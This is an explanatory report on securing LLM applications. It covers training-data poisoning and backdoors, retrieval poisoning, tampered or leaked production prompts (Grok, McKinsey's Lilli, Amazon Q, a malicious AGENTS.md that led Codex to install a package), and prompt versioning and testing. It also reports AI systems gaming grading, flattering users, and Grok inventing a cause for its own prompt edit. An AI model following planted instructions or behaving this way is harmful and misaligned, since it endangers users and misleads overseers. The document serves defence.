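In *PoisonForge* (2026), Sun, Suri and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make each model insert a chosen name, place, animal or year whenever it did one kind of writing task, such as composing a poem from a title, so the task itself was the trigger. Across all variants, the attack worked 38.8% of the time on average, and for 11 of the 12 models it worked more than 70% of the time in the variant they were most vulnerable to. The planted word almost never appeared in other tasks, and scores on standard tests changed by about one point.

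None of the 1,000 clean examples came from the targeted task, so nothing in them contradicted the poison. The retailer could be in a similar position if the supplier is small and nearly all its complaints carry the wrong label. The training data would then contain little to teach the sorting model the right label, and several hundred bad examples would be a lot. Thousands of correctly labelled tickets about the same supplier would compete with the bad ones. Sun and colleagues tested writing tasks, not sorting, so their results give the retailer reason to worry and to check, but don't predict what would happen to its model.

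This kind of competition may also explain why researchers disagree about whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that the share mattered. They took text written by a model told to admire a particular person, country or religion, and removed every visible reference to that subject. Models fine-tuned on the remaining text came to favour the same subject. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, a 40% share in both cases.

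Souly's backdoor had a trigger, but the experiment in which Draganov and colleagues compared poisoned shares did not. Without a trigger, every clean example also affects the general habits that the poison is meant to change. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) likewise found that when poison degrades a model's general quality, the damage grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share. None of the three studies was designed to test this explanation, but it fits all of their results.

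Adding clean data can make an attack more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests that all mentioned the same user name. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. A copy trained on those lists and 100,000 clean lists written for other users answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared, and never otherwise.

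According to the researchers, the task and the name always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training can't separate their effects and tends to link German to the task. They say the clean lists, which show the same task without the name or the German influence, leave the name as the explanation. Longer training on the poison alone didn't have this effect, and twenty times as much poison gave at most 4%.

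They found the same pattern with training examples in which an assistant gamed its grading under an instruction that invited it to. Under that instruction, the model gave harmful or hostile answers 6.7% of the time when trained on these examples alone, and 15.7% when clean examples were mixed in. A developer who tests a suspect batch by fine-tuning a model on it alone could therefore pass one that becomes dangerous in the full training set.

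### Documents fetched at question time

An attacker can target retrieval without affecting training by getting a page into the collection that the application searches. The page has to be similar enough to a likely question for the software to fetch it, and it must change the model's answer even though the model also reads genuine pages.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a system that fetched five passages for each of 100 general-knowledge questions. With one planted passage per question, the attacker's false answer appeared in 60 of the 100 replies. With five, enough to fill every slot, it appeared in 96. Some replies mentioned the false answer only to reject it. When the researchers had another model judge whether each reply endorsed it, the count for one planted passage fell from 60 to 35.

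Results differ on how much a larger document collection protects against poisoning. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) cites the original attack, in which planting five texts per question among millions of documents succeeded 90% to 97% of the time. In a later reproduction, cited in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), success fell as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. According to *Confundo* (2026), slightly rephrasing the question can halve an attack's effect, so published success rates are probably too high for attackers who don't know the exact wording.

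A shop's help pages are among the more vulnerable collections. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes a small rulebook in which one planted rule made up 1.6% of the collection, and the software fetched it for about 85% of prompts. The model may not rely on a page it fetches, but the retailer's assistant would fetch the false page for most questions.

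Dahal and Xiong also tested defences. A detector that looked for suspicious retrieval scores caught 59 of the 60 false answers when there was one planted passage, and none when there were five. Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence increased endorsements from 35 to 61. A method that filters passages and then resolves conflicts between them reduced endorsements from 35 to 11. Keeping strangers' posts out of the index prevents them from planting passages there, but it also excludes any useful answers customers write.

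### Outside the laboratory

Souly, Hu and their colleagues put the poison directly into data they controlled. Graf and colleagues estimated how much would reach training data if somebody posted it in web comment sections. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated the posting on 181,857 pages from a large public web crawl. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. Of the comments they inserted there, 71.9% survived when software extracted the plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that one open developer uses. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of the pages would carry a poisoned comment into the training data.

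At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage. The 250-document result may not apply to these comments, though, because Graf's comments averaged 37.5 words and Souly's documents 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only a few per cent as much poisoned text. Graf and colleagues also examined advertisements, but these failed because their content never reached the extracted text.

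The bot networks needed for such a campaign already exist. They spread propaganda and comment spam to human readers, and Graf and colleagues based their attack on them. To show that planted text changed a model, an investigator would have to establish that the text got through the developer's collection and filters, and that a model trained without it behaves differently. Usually only the developer has the data and computers to check this. A chatbot repeating a planted claim isn't enough evidence, because it may have just fetched the page rather than learned the claim in training.

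Carlini and colleagues found no past attacks on image datasets, but this is weak evidence either way, because a good backdoor stays invisible until someone uses the trigger.

### What the defences have been shown to do

Filtering removes a lot of poison by accident. In Graf's simulation, the filters discarded most pages with planted comments, but also most pages with natural comments. They screen out poor writing, so an attacker who writes well may get past them. Removing duplicate documents in the same test did not change how much poison survived. Having another model rewrite the training text, which some developers already do, worked better against gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted false claims kept their meaning.

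Filters for poisoned data catch some attacks and miss others. Draganov and colleagues found that a word-frequency check and a review by another model each caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset. Against their own attack, neither caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when they told the reviewing model exactly how the attack worked and what its subject was. Rewriting every answer weakened the effect, in some models by more than half, but didn't reliably stop it. In the main tests the attacker had written the whole dataset, so the result applies best to a company that buys synthetic training text from a supplier it doesn't know.

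Filtering could also strengthen a backdoor if it replaced most of the poisoned examples in a heavily poisoned dataset with clean ones of the same kind. When Clarke and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 examples, the German backdoor was strongest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and absent when all of them were.

Excluding whole sources from the training data, such as comment sections or pages that accept anonymous posts, doesn't require recognising the poisoned text, but it also discards honest text. Graf and colleagues recommend it as one of several measures, but did not test it on a trained model. Further training on clean data avoids that loss, and Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. Hu's backdoor barely weakened after clean training.

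Retraining without the suspect batch has the clearest rationale. In Clarke's experiments, models trained only on the clean examples showed no backdoor. For a simple attack, removing every poisoned document may not be necessary, since Souly and colleagues got a reliable effect from 250 documents but not from 100. The retailer has to start from version 6, because continuing from version 7 would only add clean training to a poisoned model. It can use its lineage records to find the suspect batch, and comparing a model trained with the batch to one trained without it is a better test than training on the batch alone.

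## What happens when someone changes or copies a production prompt?

Retraining the sorting model without the suspect tickets could take the retailer days, but a single edit to the system prompt changes the answers customers get from the larger, rented model. The application sends that prompt with every question, so the edit affects every later answer. If the application reads the prompt from a database, someone can change it without releasing new code, which is the step at which most companies review and test changes.

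A production prompt is all the standing text that a live application or working agent gives its model, including the system prompt.

| Part | What it does | At the retailer | What a small edit could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | "Pass any dispute about money to staff" | Without that line, the assistant settles disputes itself |
| Worked examples | Show the model answers to imitate | Three good replies about late parcels | One altered reply gets it offering vouchers |
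| Tool descriptions | Explain which functions the model can ask the application to run, and when | "Look up an order by its number" | The model sends customers' details where it shouldn't |
| Instruction files | Tell coding agents how to work on a project | A text file beside the website's code | The agent installs an attacker's software |

Different people can reach each of these, including employees, intruders, and people who wrote a prompt or file that the company later adopted.

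### An edit from inside: Grok

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then answered questions about baseball, video games and the streaming service HBO with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk has repeated and the South African government denies. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true, Grok replied about the same subject. The Associated Press interviewed her for its report (Newsday, 2025).

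xAI explained itself late the next day. In the statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one had got round it. xAI didn't name anyone or describe how. Grok itself produced a reply blaming a "rogue employee", which is worth nothing as evidence, because a chatbot cannot see who edited its prompt.

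A chatbot's answers usually vary, but Grok's kept making nearly identical points. Working from the outside, Golbeck concluded that someone had written the response in and had made a mistake that triggered it far too often. If she is right, people noticed the edit because it was clumsy. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa would have attracted much less attention. Grok was also replying in public, where strangers could compare answers, whereas the retailer's customers each see one private conversation.

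xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and to have a team watching Grok's answers around the clock. The second promise matters most for unauthorised edits. It came three months after a similar episode, in which Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said then that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. A review that staff can skip depends on their good behaviour, and twice in three months that wasn't enough.

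Golbeck was also worried about authorised edits. She told the Associated Press that the people in charge of such systems could easily manipulate the version of the truth the systems give. Review does not stop an instruction that management wants. Publishing the prompts helps because outsiders can object to what they read, although they have to trust that the published text is the one in use.

### Access from outside: McKinsey's Lilli

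An outsider has to break in before changing a prompt that an employee may already have permission to edit. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by the security startup CodeWall, describes how CodeWall's AI agent found a way into Lilli, McKinsey's in-house assistant, on 28 February 2026. Lilli answers consultants' questions from the firm's own research. The agent came across public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which an application accepts particular kinds of request. Twenty-two of the endpoints didn't require a login, and one of those saved users' searches to the database.

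Lilli's programmers had only partly protected that endpoint with parameterised queries. The sender of a request chooses both its field names and its values. The software passed the values as parameters but pasted the names straight into the SQL command, so the agent could put SQL there. The usual remedy is to accept only names from a fixed list, because parameters can't protect them. The agent learned a little more about the command from each error message, and after fifteen attempts it was receiving live data. CodeWall claims that it had full read and write access to the production database within two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the job used $20 worth of tokens.

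CodeWall says the same database held Lilli's system prompts, so one write command could have replaced the instructions for an assistant built for more than 43,000 employees. An attacker could have skewed its financial advice, removed its instructions to refuse certain requests, or told it to include confidential material in answers that consultants might paste into client documents. CodeWall says it did only what it needed to verify the flaw, and there is no report of anyone changing a prompt.

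CodeWall lists 95 configurations, covering 12 types of model, among the things its agent could see beyond the database. It never said how many prompts an attacker could have rewritten, but several accounts put the number of exposed prompts at 95. The phrase "95 writable system prompts" came from Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian company Dream11, quoted in The Stack. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), a commentary by Jon Iwry of the business school's Accountable AI Lab, repeats it.

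McKinsey told The Stack that it fixed the flaw within hours. It also said that an outside forensics firm had helped it investigate and found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data or confidential client information. Its statement didn't mention the prompts or confirm CodeWall's count of 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files.

In the most careful criticism, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, the security analyst Edward Kiledjian (2026) finds the flaw credible but the claimed scope unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots, and its figures could be records that its agent retrieved or row counts that the agent inferred. Kiledjian also separates what an intruder could reach, what they opened and what they took, which CodeWall doesn't always distinguish. This matters for the prompts because an injection flaw gives an attacker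 only the privileges of the database login behind it, and CodeWall didn't show what that login could do. He also rejects CodeWall's claim that altering a prompt leaves no trace in the logs, since that depends on whether the owner logs database changes.

In partial answer, Price told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had proofread and amended CodeWall's post before the two sides agreed on a publication date. If so, McKinsey could have objected to any wildly wrong figure, though it may have cared more about removing details useful to attackers. Price also argues that McKinsey's public policy on reporting security flaws amounted to permission for the test. Kiledjian doubts that such a policy covers going through a production database.

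CodeWall sells automated security testing, so a story about AI hacking AI is good publicity for it. Kiledjian calls the incident a conventional application failure on a platform that happens to run AI. Michael D'Angelo, co-founder of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, largely agrees. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, he traces the break-in to exposed endpoints, missing logins and unsafe SQL, and argues that AI affected only how far the damage could spread.

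The entry point is familiar. The damage is less so, though intruders have always been able to alter settings in a database. If somebody changes the limit in the retailer's refund calculator, the sums come out wrong and a clerk can check them. A change to the assistant's prompt is harder to notice, because the replies still read well and already varied from day to day. Iwry therefore suggests that after a break-in a company should ask whether the intruder altered the model's behaviour, as well as what data they took. The retailer can reduce the risk by giving the customer-facing part of its application a database login that can read prompts but not write them.

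### Prompts that someone else wrote

Developers also copy prompts from each other. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building LLM applications, hosts a public library of prompts and ready-made agents on its LangSmith platform. In 2024 the security firm Noma found that a published agent could carry a hidden setting that sent all its traffic through the publisher's server. Anyone who tried such an agent would hand over their questions, their uploaded files and possibly their OpenAI API key, with no sign that anything was wrong. Copying the agent into a company's own workspace copied the setting as well. The Hacker News (2025), which names no victims, reports that Noma notified LangChain on 29 October 2024 and that LangChain fixed the flaw on 6 November, adding a warning for users who copy such agents.

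The danger was in the settings stored with the agent's prompt, so reading the prompt wouldn't have helped, since its wording could be harmless. LangChain's toolkit for programmers had a related problem. It fetched public prompts and applied whatever configuration came with them, so a stranger's prompt could redirect an application's requests to the stranger's server, sometimes with credentials attached. The toolkit now refuses public prompts unless a programmer turns on an option whose name starts with "dangerously". The block doesn't apply to prompts from a company's own workspace, so someone with a leaked LangSmith key could still replace one there. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, advises developers to treat prompts as "executable configuration" and review them as they would code.

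A tampered prompt can also arrive inside a product from a large supplier. In July 2025 Amazon released a version of its Q coding add-on for the Visual Studio Code editor that contained text planted by an intruder. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported the incident. The text was a plain-English instruction for an AI agent to restore the computer to a nearly new state and delete the user's cloud resources. The intruder said they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater".

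Amazon's cloud division traced the intrusion to a GitHub credential with broader permissions than it needed. The intruder used it to add the text to the assistant's public code, and the release process automatically included the text in a new version, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). A syntax error kept the text from running, so nobody was harmed, though the intruder may never have meant the attack to work. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) puts total installations at over 964,000, but that covers every version since launch, and Amazon's bulletin gives no count for the tampered one. Amazon withdrew that version and issued a clean one.

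Coding agents raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because they look for instruction files in whatever folder they are working in. These files are usually named AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which the firm Forever Security found a hostile AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. A website can save a file there without the user's approval, but nobody found out how this one got there. The file looked like dull engineering guidelines and instructed OpenAI's coding agent Codex to install a malicious package (a bundle of ready-made code). Forever's software stopped the installation.

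Operating systems ask before they run a downloaded program, but AGENTS.md is only text, so it triggers no warning. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file in any folder it trusts, which includes Downloads once the user has worked there. In Forever's tests, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malicious package, Codex followed the file in more than 90% of attempts. It first changed its own settings for the whole computer, so every later session on any project would run the attacker's command. The file was 13 kilobytes long, and its length helped the attack, because Codex refused a short request to install the package.

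The researchers then wrote their own file for Claude Code. They found Claude much harder to fool, but eventually succeeded with a different attack, which presented a settings change as the company's internal gateway. Claude made the change about half the time. Its requests then went to the researchers' server with the credential that kept the user logged in, which was enough to take over the account. Because the attacks differed, the 90% and 50% success rates aren't directly comparable, and neither measures how common such files are. Forever sells protection against these files and has described one found in the wild. A 50% success rate would still be enough for an attacker who can place the file on many computers. Amazon fixed a similar weakness in its coding tools in June 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) warns that commands in a hostile project's configuration files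 could run automatically once the user agreed to trust the project.

Some people install the tampered instructions themselves. The security company Check Point examined Haiou, a bundle that people use to jailbreak Codex. Haiou also rewrites the agent's global instructions, which apply to every project, so that Codex responds to an ordinary greeting by advertising a particular AI gateway, a service that passes requests on to models. Drimel (2026), in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk*, calls this "prompt adware". Check Point saw no data theft and has no sign that the gateway is malicious. The bundle's developer had also experimented with Claude Code, which recognised the injected instruction and declined to follow it when Check Point tested it.

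An advert in reply to "hello" is easy to spot, but Drimel is more concerned that the same method could tilt technical advice towards one supplier, which a user would have little reason to question. El Comercio's *'Prompt Adware', la nueva amenaza de seguridad empresarial* lists Check Point's recommendations, which include reviewing third-party prompts and watching for changes to global instruction files. Those files are small and seldom change, so monitoring them should take little effort.

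Ordinary businesses may already be altering consumer assistants in a similar way. Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* describes "Ask AI" buttons on websites, which open a chatbot with a question already filled in. The question can include an instruction for the chatbot to store in its memory, the notes that it adds to later conversations. The user gets the summary they asked for, but the chatbot also keeps a preference that they didn't choose. Reflectiz, which sells website security, cites a February 2026 count by Microsoft that found 31 companies doing this, with more than 50 different prompts in 60 days.

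### How hidden text gets out

Someone who only copies a prompt changes nothing for customers, but learns how the application works. CodeWall says Lilli's configurations revealed its safety rules and which fine-tuned models it ran. Attackers of AI agents seem to want this kind of information early. *Attackers target AI agents with prompt & tool hacks* (Salivio, 2026) reports that Mateo Rojas-Carulla, who leads agent security research at Check Point, described attempts to extract internal instructions as among the first attacks on agents.

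A chatbot can leak a lot of information while keeping its system prompt secret. The security company Quarkslab tested a customer's support assistant before launch. El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, reports more than 200 attempts to make it disclose something. The first 129 asked the assistant about itself in various indirect ways, and all of them failed. The testers then began specifying the format of its answers instead. The first attempt at this failed, but the second got something back.

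The assistant's tools gave the model structured data, which it normally turned into a sentence or two for the customer. When a tester asked an ordinary question and requested the answer as raw data, the model copied out what it had received. The output showed which tool the model had called and with what arguments, which documents it had fetched, and how a safety classifier (a model that labels messages as risky or not) had labelled the conversation. The testers then used a small script to collect internal procedures written for support staff, one subject at a time. The assistant's instruction not to talk about itself didn't prevent this, because the testers' questions weren't about the assistant.

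El Yadini couldn't show the customer's system and rebuilt the attack on an imitation, so the published examples illustrate the method but don't show how often it succeeds. In the imitation, the server passed the model's output to the user without checking it. El Yadini regards filtering that output as the only reliable fix. A filter will catch the formats its author thought of, but it may miss the same facts in another language or spread over several replies. It is safer to remove unneeded fields before the model reads a tool's output, and to keep staff procedures out of the collection that a customer's question can search, because the model can't repeat what it never received.

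Quarkslab's customer would have done well on a test for "system prompt leakage", an entry on OWASP's 2025 list of LLM risks, because its system prompt never leaked. The broader 2026 entry, "hidden context exposure", covers the information that did leak. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* includes even the input formats of the model's tools. Akamai, which sells web security, attributes the changes to the list to the way AI applications are developing. An assistant that only chats has little to hide besides its system prompt, but one that searches documents and calls tools reads far more text that its owner never meant customers to see.

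### Writing a prompt as if customers could read it

OWASP advises assuming that outsiders can discover the prompt's contents, so the retailer should leave out customers' names and anything embarrassing, as well as passwords and API keys. It also shouldn't rely on the prompt to decide who may see or do what. Telling the assistant to show order details only to the customer who placed the order is useful, but the limits on its database login have to enforce that rule so that someone who copies the prompt still can't break it.

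Companies have some reason to keep their prompts secret. A good prompt can take weeks of adjustment, and a competitor could copy it in a minute, although the competitor wouldn't get the retailer's help pages, its fine-tuned model or its connection to the order system. Attackers also save time if they know the rules in advance. So it still makes sense to tell the assistant not to recite its instructions. This takes one sentence, and Quarkslab's testers never got past that kind of rule to the system prompt itself. But the retailer shouldn't build anything that depends on the assistant obeying it.

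Rules against fraud are the hardest to write this way. If the prompt tells the assistant to accept claims under £20 without a photograph, a customer who reads it could falsely claim £19 for a chipped mug every week. If the refund software itself counts each customer's claims and sends the second to a member of staff, a customer who knows the rule can get only one such claim through without review.

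## How are prompts versioned, tested and rolled back?

Suppose the retailer rewrites its system prompt so that a customer could safely read it. It now needs evidence that the model answers questions as well with the new prompt as with the old one, and a way to restore the old prompt if it doesn't. Programmers have long handled ordinary code this way, keeping every past version, running automatic tests before a release, and returning to an earlier version when something breaks. Prompts mostly get less care, at least in public projects.

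### What developers write down

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) tracked prompt changes in public Python projects on GitHub that had at least 50 stars, ten contributors and six months of activity. It found 1,262 changes in 243 of these projects. Developers save edits in batches called commits, each with a short message. Of 931 commit messages, 204 mentioned the prompt change. Of those, 142 were as vague as "Update prompts", and only 62 explained what had changed or why.

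GitHub keeps a prompt's old and new wording, but the reason for the change is missing. Someone will want it later, when a line in the prompt looks pointless and nobody remembers which complaint it answered. Developers added material more than three times as often as they removed it. A model flagged 205 edits that might contradict the rest of the prompt, and a manual check confirmed 15, including one that asked for chapters of a meaningful length and then added "Keep it short!" The check covered only the flagged edits, so it may have missed others.

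The researchers then tried to check whether prompt edits had the intended effect. Of 101 projects with documented changes, only 7 had usable test cases or example inputs. The model's answers changed as intended in four, stayed the same in two, and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate how often edits work as intended.

*Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (Li, Masri and colleagues, 2025) covers 24,800 prompts in 92 repositories (project folders) that hold prompts and no program code. About 10% of the prompts were exact duplicates, 55% had a spelling error, and only 5 of the 67 general collections named any authors. Eight repositories held 91% of the prompts, so the duplicate and spelling rates mostly describe a few large collections. The automatic spelling checker also probably counted some jargon as errors. Li and colleagues note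 that GitHub offers tools to check code automatically before a project accepts it, but none to check the quality of prompts.

Instruction files for coding agents get even less attention. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) covers 12,110 such files for the AI code editor Cursor. Developers never changed 67.3% of the files after creating them, and 95.8% had only one contributor. Of the commits that added one, 60.7% changed more than ten files, so a reviewer could easily overlook it. But most of the projects were small and had one maintainer, and Cursor has since moved to newer formats.

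*Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 74 software professionals and found that 46% never reused a prompt and that three people followed their organisation's standards. The survey covered prompts that people type to get help with programming, so it is weak evidence about prompts inside products. The other evidence comes from public repositories, and a company's private practice could be better or worse.

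### What a version has to include

Saving the prompt's wording isn't enough to reproduce an answer, because the answer also depends on everything else the model receives and on how the application runs the model. For the retailer's assistant, a version should fix all of these parts. The values are invented.

| Part | Entry for version 12 | If someone changes only this |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and worked examples | Two text files, each with a hash | The assistant follows different rules |
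| Template | The script that joins instructions, help pages and conversation | The model may confuse who said what |
| Model snapshot | The dated name of one release | The same words get different answers |
| Sampling settings | Low randomness, at most 400 tokens | Replies vary more or stop halfway |
| Tool descriptions | Order look-up, parcel tracking | The model looks up orders at the wrong time |
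| Retrieval settings | Five pages, the embedding model's name, the index date | The model reads different help pages |

The retailer lists these entries in one file and hashes the file, so changing any entry gives a new hash. The application records the hash with every reply, so staff can trace a bad answer to the version that produced it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests after a change to the model, the prompt templates or the retrieval ranking, and after any major update to the documents.

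The hash covers only the name of the rented model, because the retailer never holds its weights.

### An unchanged prompt on a changed model

Providers, the companies that run rented models, often offer both an alias, which points to whichever release the provider currently prefers, and a snapshot name, which is meant to stay with one release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers. Five documented a snapshot that customers could stay on, and two published a list of which snapshot each alias stood for. One DeepSeek alias pointed to ten successive releases over nineteen months. OpenAI's *Changelog* warns that its "chat-latest" name will regularly switch releases, and recommends a different model for live applications.

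The same prompt can produce different results when the model behind it changes. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two versions of GPT-4, three months apart, the same questions about prime numbers. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version was less inclined to reason step by step when asked. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared long conversations with simulated users who were slipping into delusion. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, but in October, under the same API name, it showed more helpful than harmful behaviour. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts and took its August figures from someone else's earlier test.

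Choosing a snapshot postpones the problem until the provider retires that snapshot. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept two prompts fixed and changed the model that graded how well passages answered search queries. On one test set, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut the share of grades that exactly matched people's from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with the other.

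Better average scores also hid new errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched people's grades more often than version 3.1 did, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had got right. The retailer can't easily predict which answers will get worse after an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested measures such as the model's own confidence and found none that predicted this across tasks.

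Even a snapshot name doesn't guarantee the same behavior, because a provider can change the filters or routing around a model and keep the name. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that let outsiders confirm that the model answering requests was the one in its published safety tests. A stronger guarantee is technically possible, since the hosting service Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old ones available.

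### Code repository or prompt registry

Many developers store prompts beside their code, and *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) collected 57,500 different ones from public GitHub repositories. The main alternative is a prompt registry, a separate database or hosted service from which the running application fetches its prompt by name. McKinsey's assistant, Lilli, similarly kept its prompts in a database.

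| | Code repository | Prompt registry |
|---|---|---|
| Who can edit | Programmers, usually after a colleague approves | Anyone with an account, which may include support staff |
| What the log holds | Author, date and exact difference, with a reason if the author gives one | Usually the same for edits through its own screens, but perhaps nothing for a direct change to the database |
| How fast staff can undo a change | As fast as they can release the application again, often minutes to hours | Seconds to minutes, by pointing the name at an earlier version |

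A prompt registry suits a company whose support staff know better than its programmers what customers misunderstand. But it can let an untested edit go straight to customers, and a muddled prompt doesn't produce an error message, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Promptware Engineering*.

The retailer can use both a repository and a registry. Staff propose edits in the repository, where a colleague reviews them and the tests run. An automatic job then copies the approved version into the registry, which nobody edits by hand. To undo a change, the person on call points the live name back at an earlier approved version, without a new release of the application.

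### How many questions the release test needs

Suppose the current prompt answers 95% of customers' questions correctly, and the retailer wants to avoid replacing it with one that answers only 90%. Staff collect past questions, agree on what a correct answer to each must contain, and run both versions on those questions.

Each answer is right or wrong, so a version's score varies by chance. If a version has probability p of being right, the variance of its score over n questions is p(1 − p)/n. If the two versions' results are independent, the variance of the gap between their scores is the sum of their variances, (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10)/n, or 0.1375/n. The gap's standard deviation, the typical size of its chance variation, is the square root of that, 0.371/√n.

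The retailer then chooses how often it will accept being wrong. With 5% significance, two equally good versions will look different in only one test in twenty, which means ignoring any gap smaller than 1.96 standard deviations. With 80% power, the test will catch a real fall four times in five. For that, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the cut-off. The true gap here is 0.05, so:

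0.05 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.371/√n

This gives √n ≈ 20.8, so n is about 430 questions per version. Detecting a fall to 85% would take about 140 questions per version, and a fall to 94% about 8,200.

A handful of trials is therefore nearly useless for detecting a difference of this size. With 20 questions per version, the worse prompt would match or beat the better one 39% of the time. With ten questions, the worse prompt would get a perfect score about 35% of the time.

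*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) shows how easily small samples mislead. The researchers gave seven Claude models 25 coding prompts and ran each prompt three to five times. A database function from one model passed every test one day and failed a safety check the next. They took this as a sign that the provider had silently changed the model. It may have, but a model that fails one time in five would often produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another, and leave open how many runs are enough.

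The retailer needs fewer questions if it asks both versions the same ones and compares each pair of answers. If the new prompt breaks 7% of answers and repairs 2%, the equivalent calculation for pairs gives about 280 questions. Asking one question forty times doesn't replace asking forty different questions, because it measures only how the versions handle that question.

A prompt can score well overall and still have a serious fault. Chishti and colleagues suggest writing down requirements for each kind of risk, testing each kind separately, and blocking the release if any falls short. The retailer might separate refunds, delivery dates, privacy and known injection attempts. The calculation then applies to each group, so a full set could run to thousands of questions. Even if none of 430 replies reveals another customer's address, the true rate of such leaks could be as high as about 0.7%,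 so the limits on the database login have to protect against the remaining risk.

Marking 860 replies at two minutes each would take one person almost 29 hours. A model can do the marking, but when Yu and colleagues tested this kind of automatic marker, their results shifted with the model version. The retailer should therefore keep the marker on a fixed snapshot and have staff mark a sample. It should also store the test questions in its own files, because OpenAI has scheduled its hosted testing platform to shut down on 30 November 2026, according to its *Working with evals*.

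*RADE* (2026) proposes a check that needs no marking, which measures how often two versions choose a different kind of outcome for the same request, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to staff. The retailer should first compare the old version with itself, since one version can choose different outcomes for the same request. In the 2023 ChatGPT work, the rates of such disagreement were 2.8% and 7.0%, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The measure would miss an answer with the wrong returns deadline, because both versions would have answered.

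When a provider retires a model snapshot, a company may want to rewrite the prompt at the same time. *AI Assurance* (2026) rates changing both at once as the riskiest kind of change and advises testing one variable at a time. The retailer would first run the old prompt on the new model before trying the new prompt.

### Two rollbacks that testing didn't prevent

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them, including when they were angry or about to do something rash. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt as a quick remedy. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

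OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that offline tests looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and went ahead. OpenAI thinks several training changes combined to cause the problem, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreeable answers, so a trial of whether users were pleased was a poor way to detect flattery.

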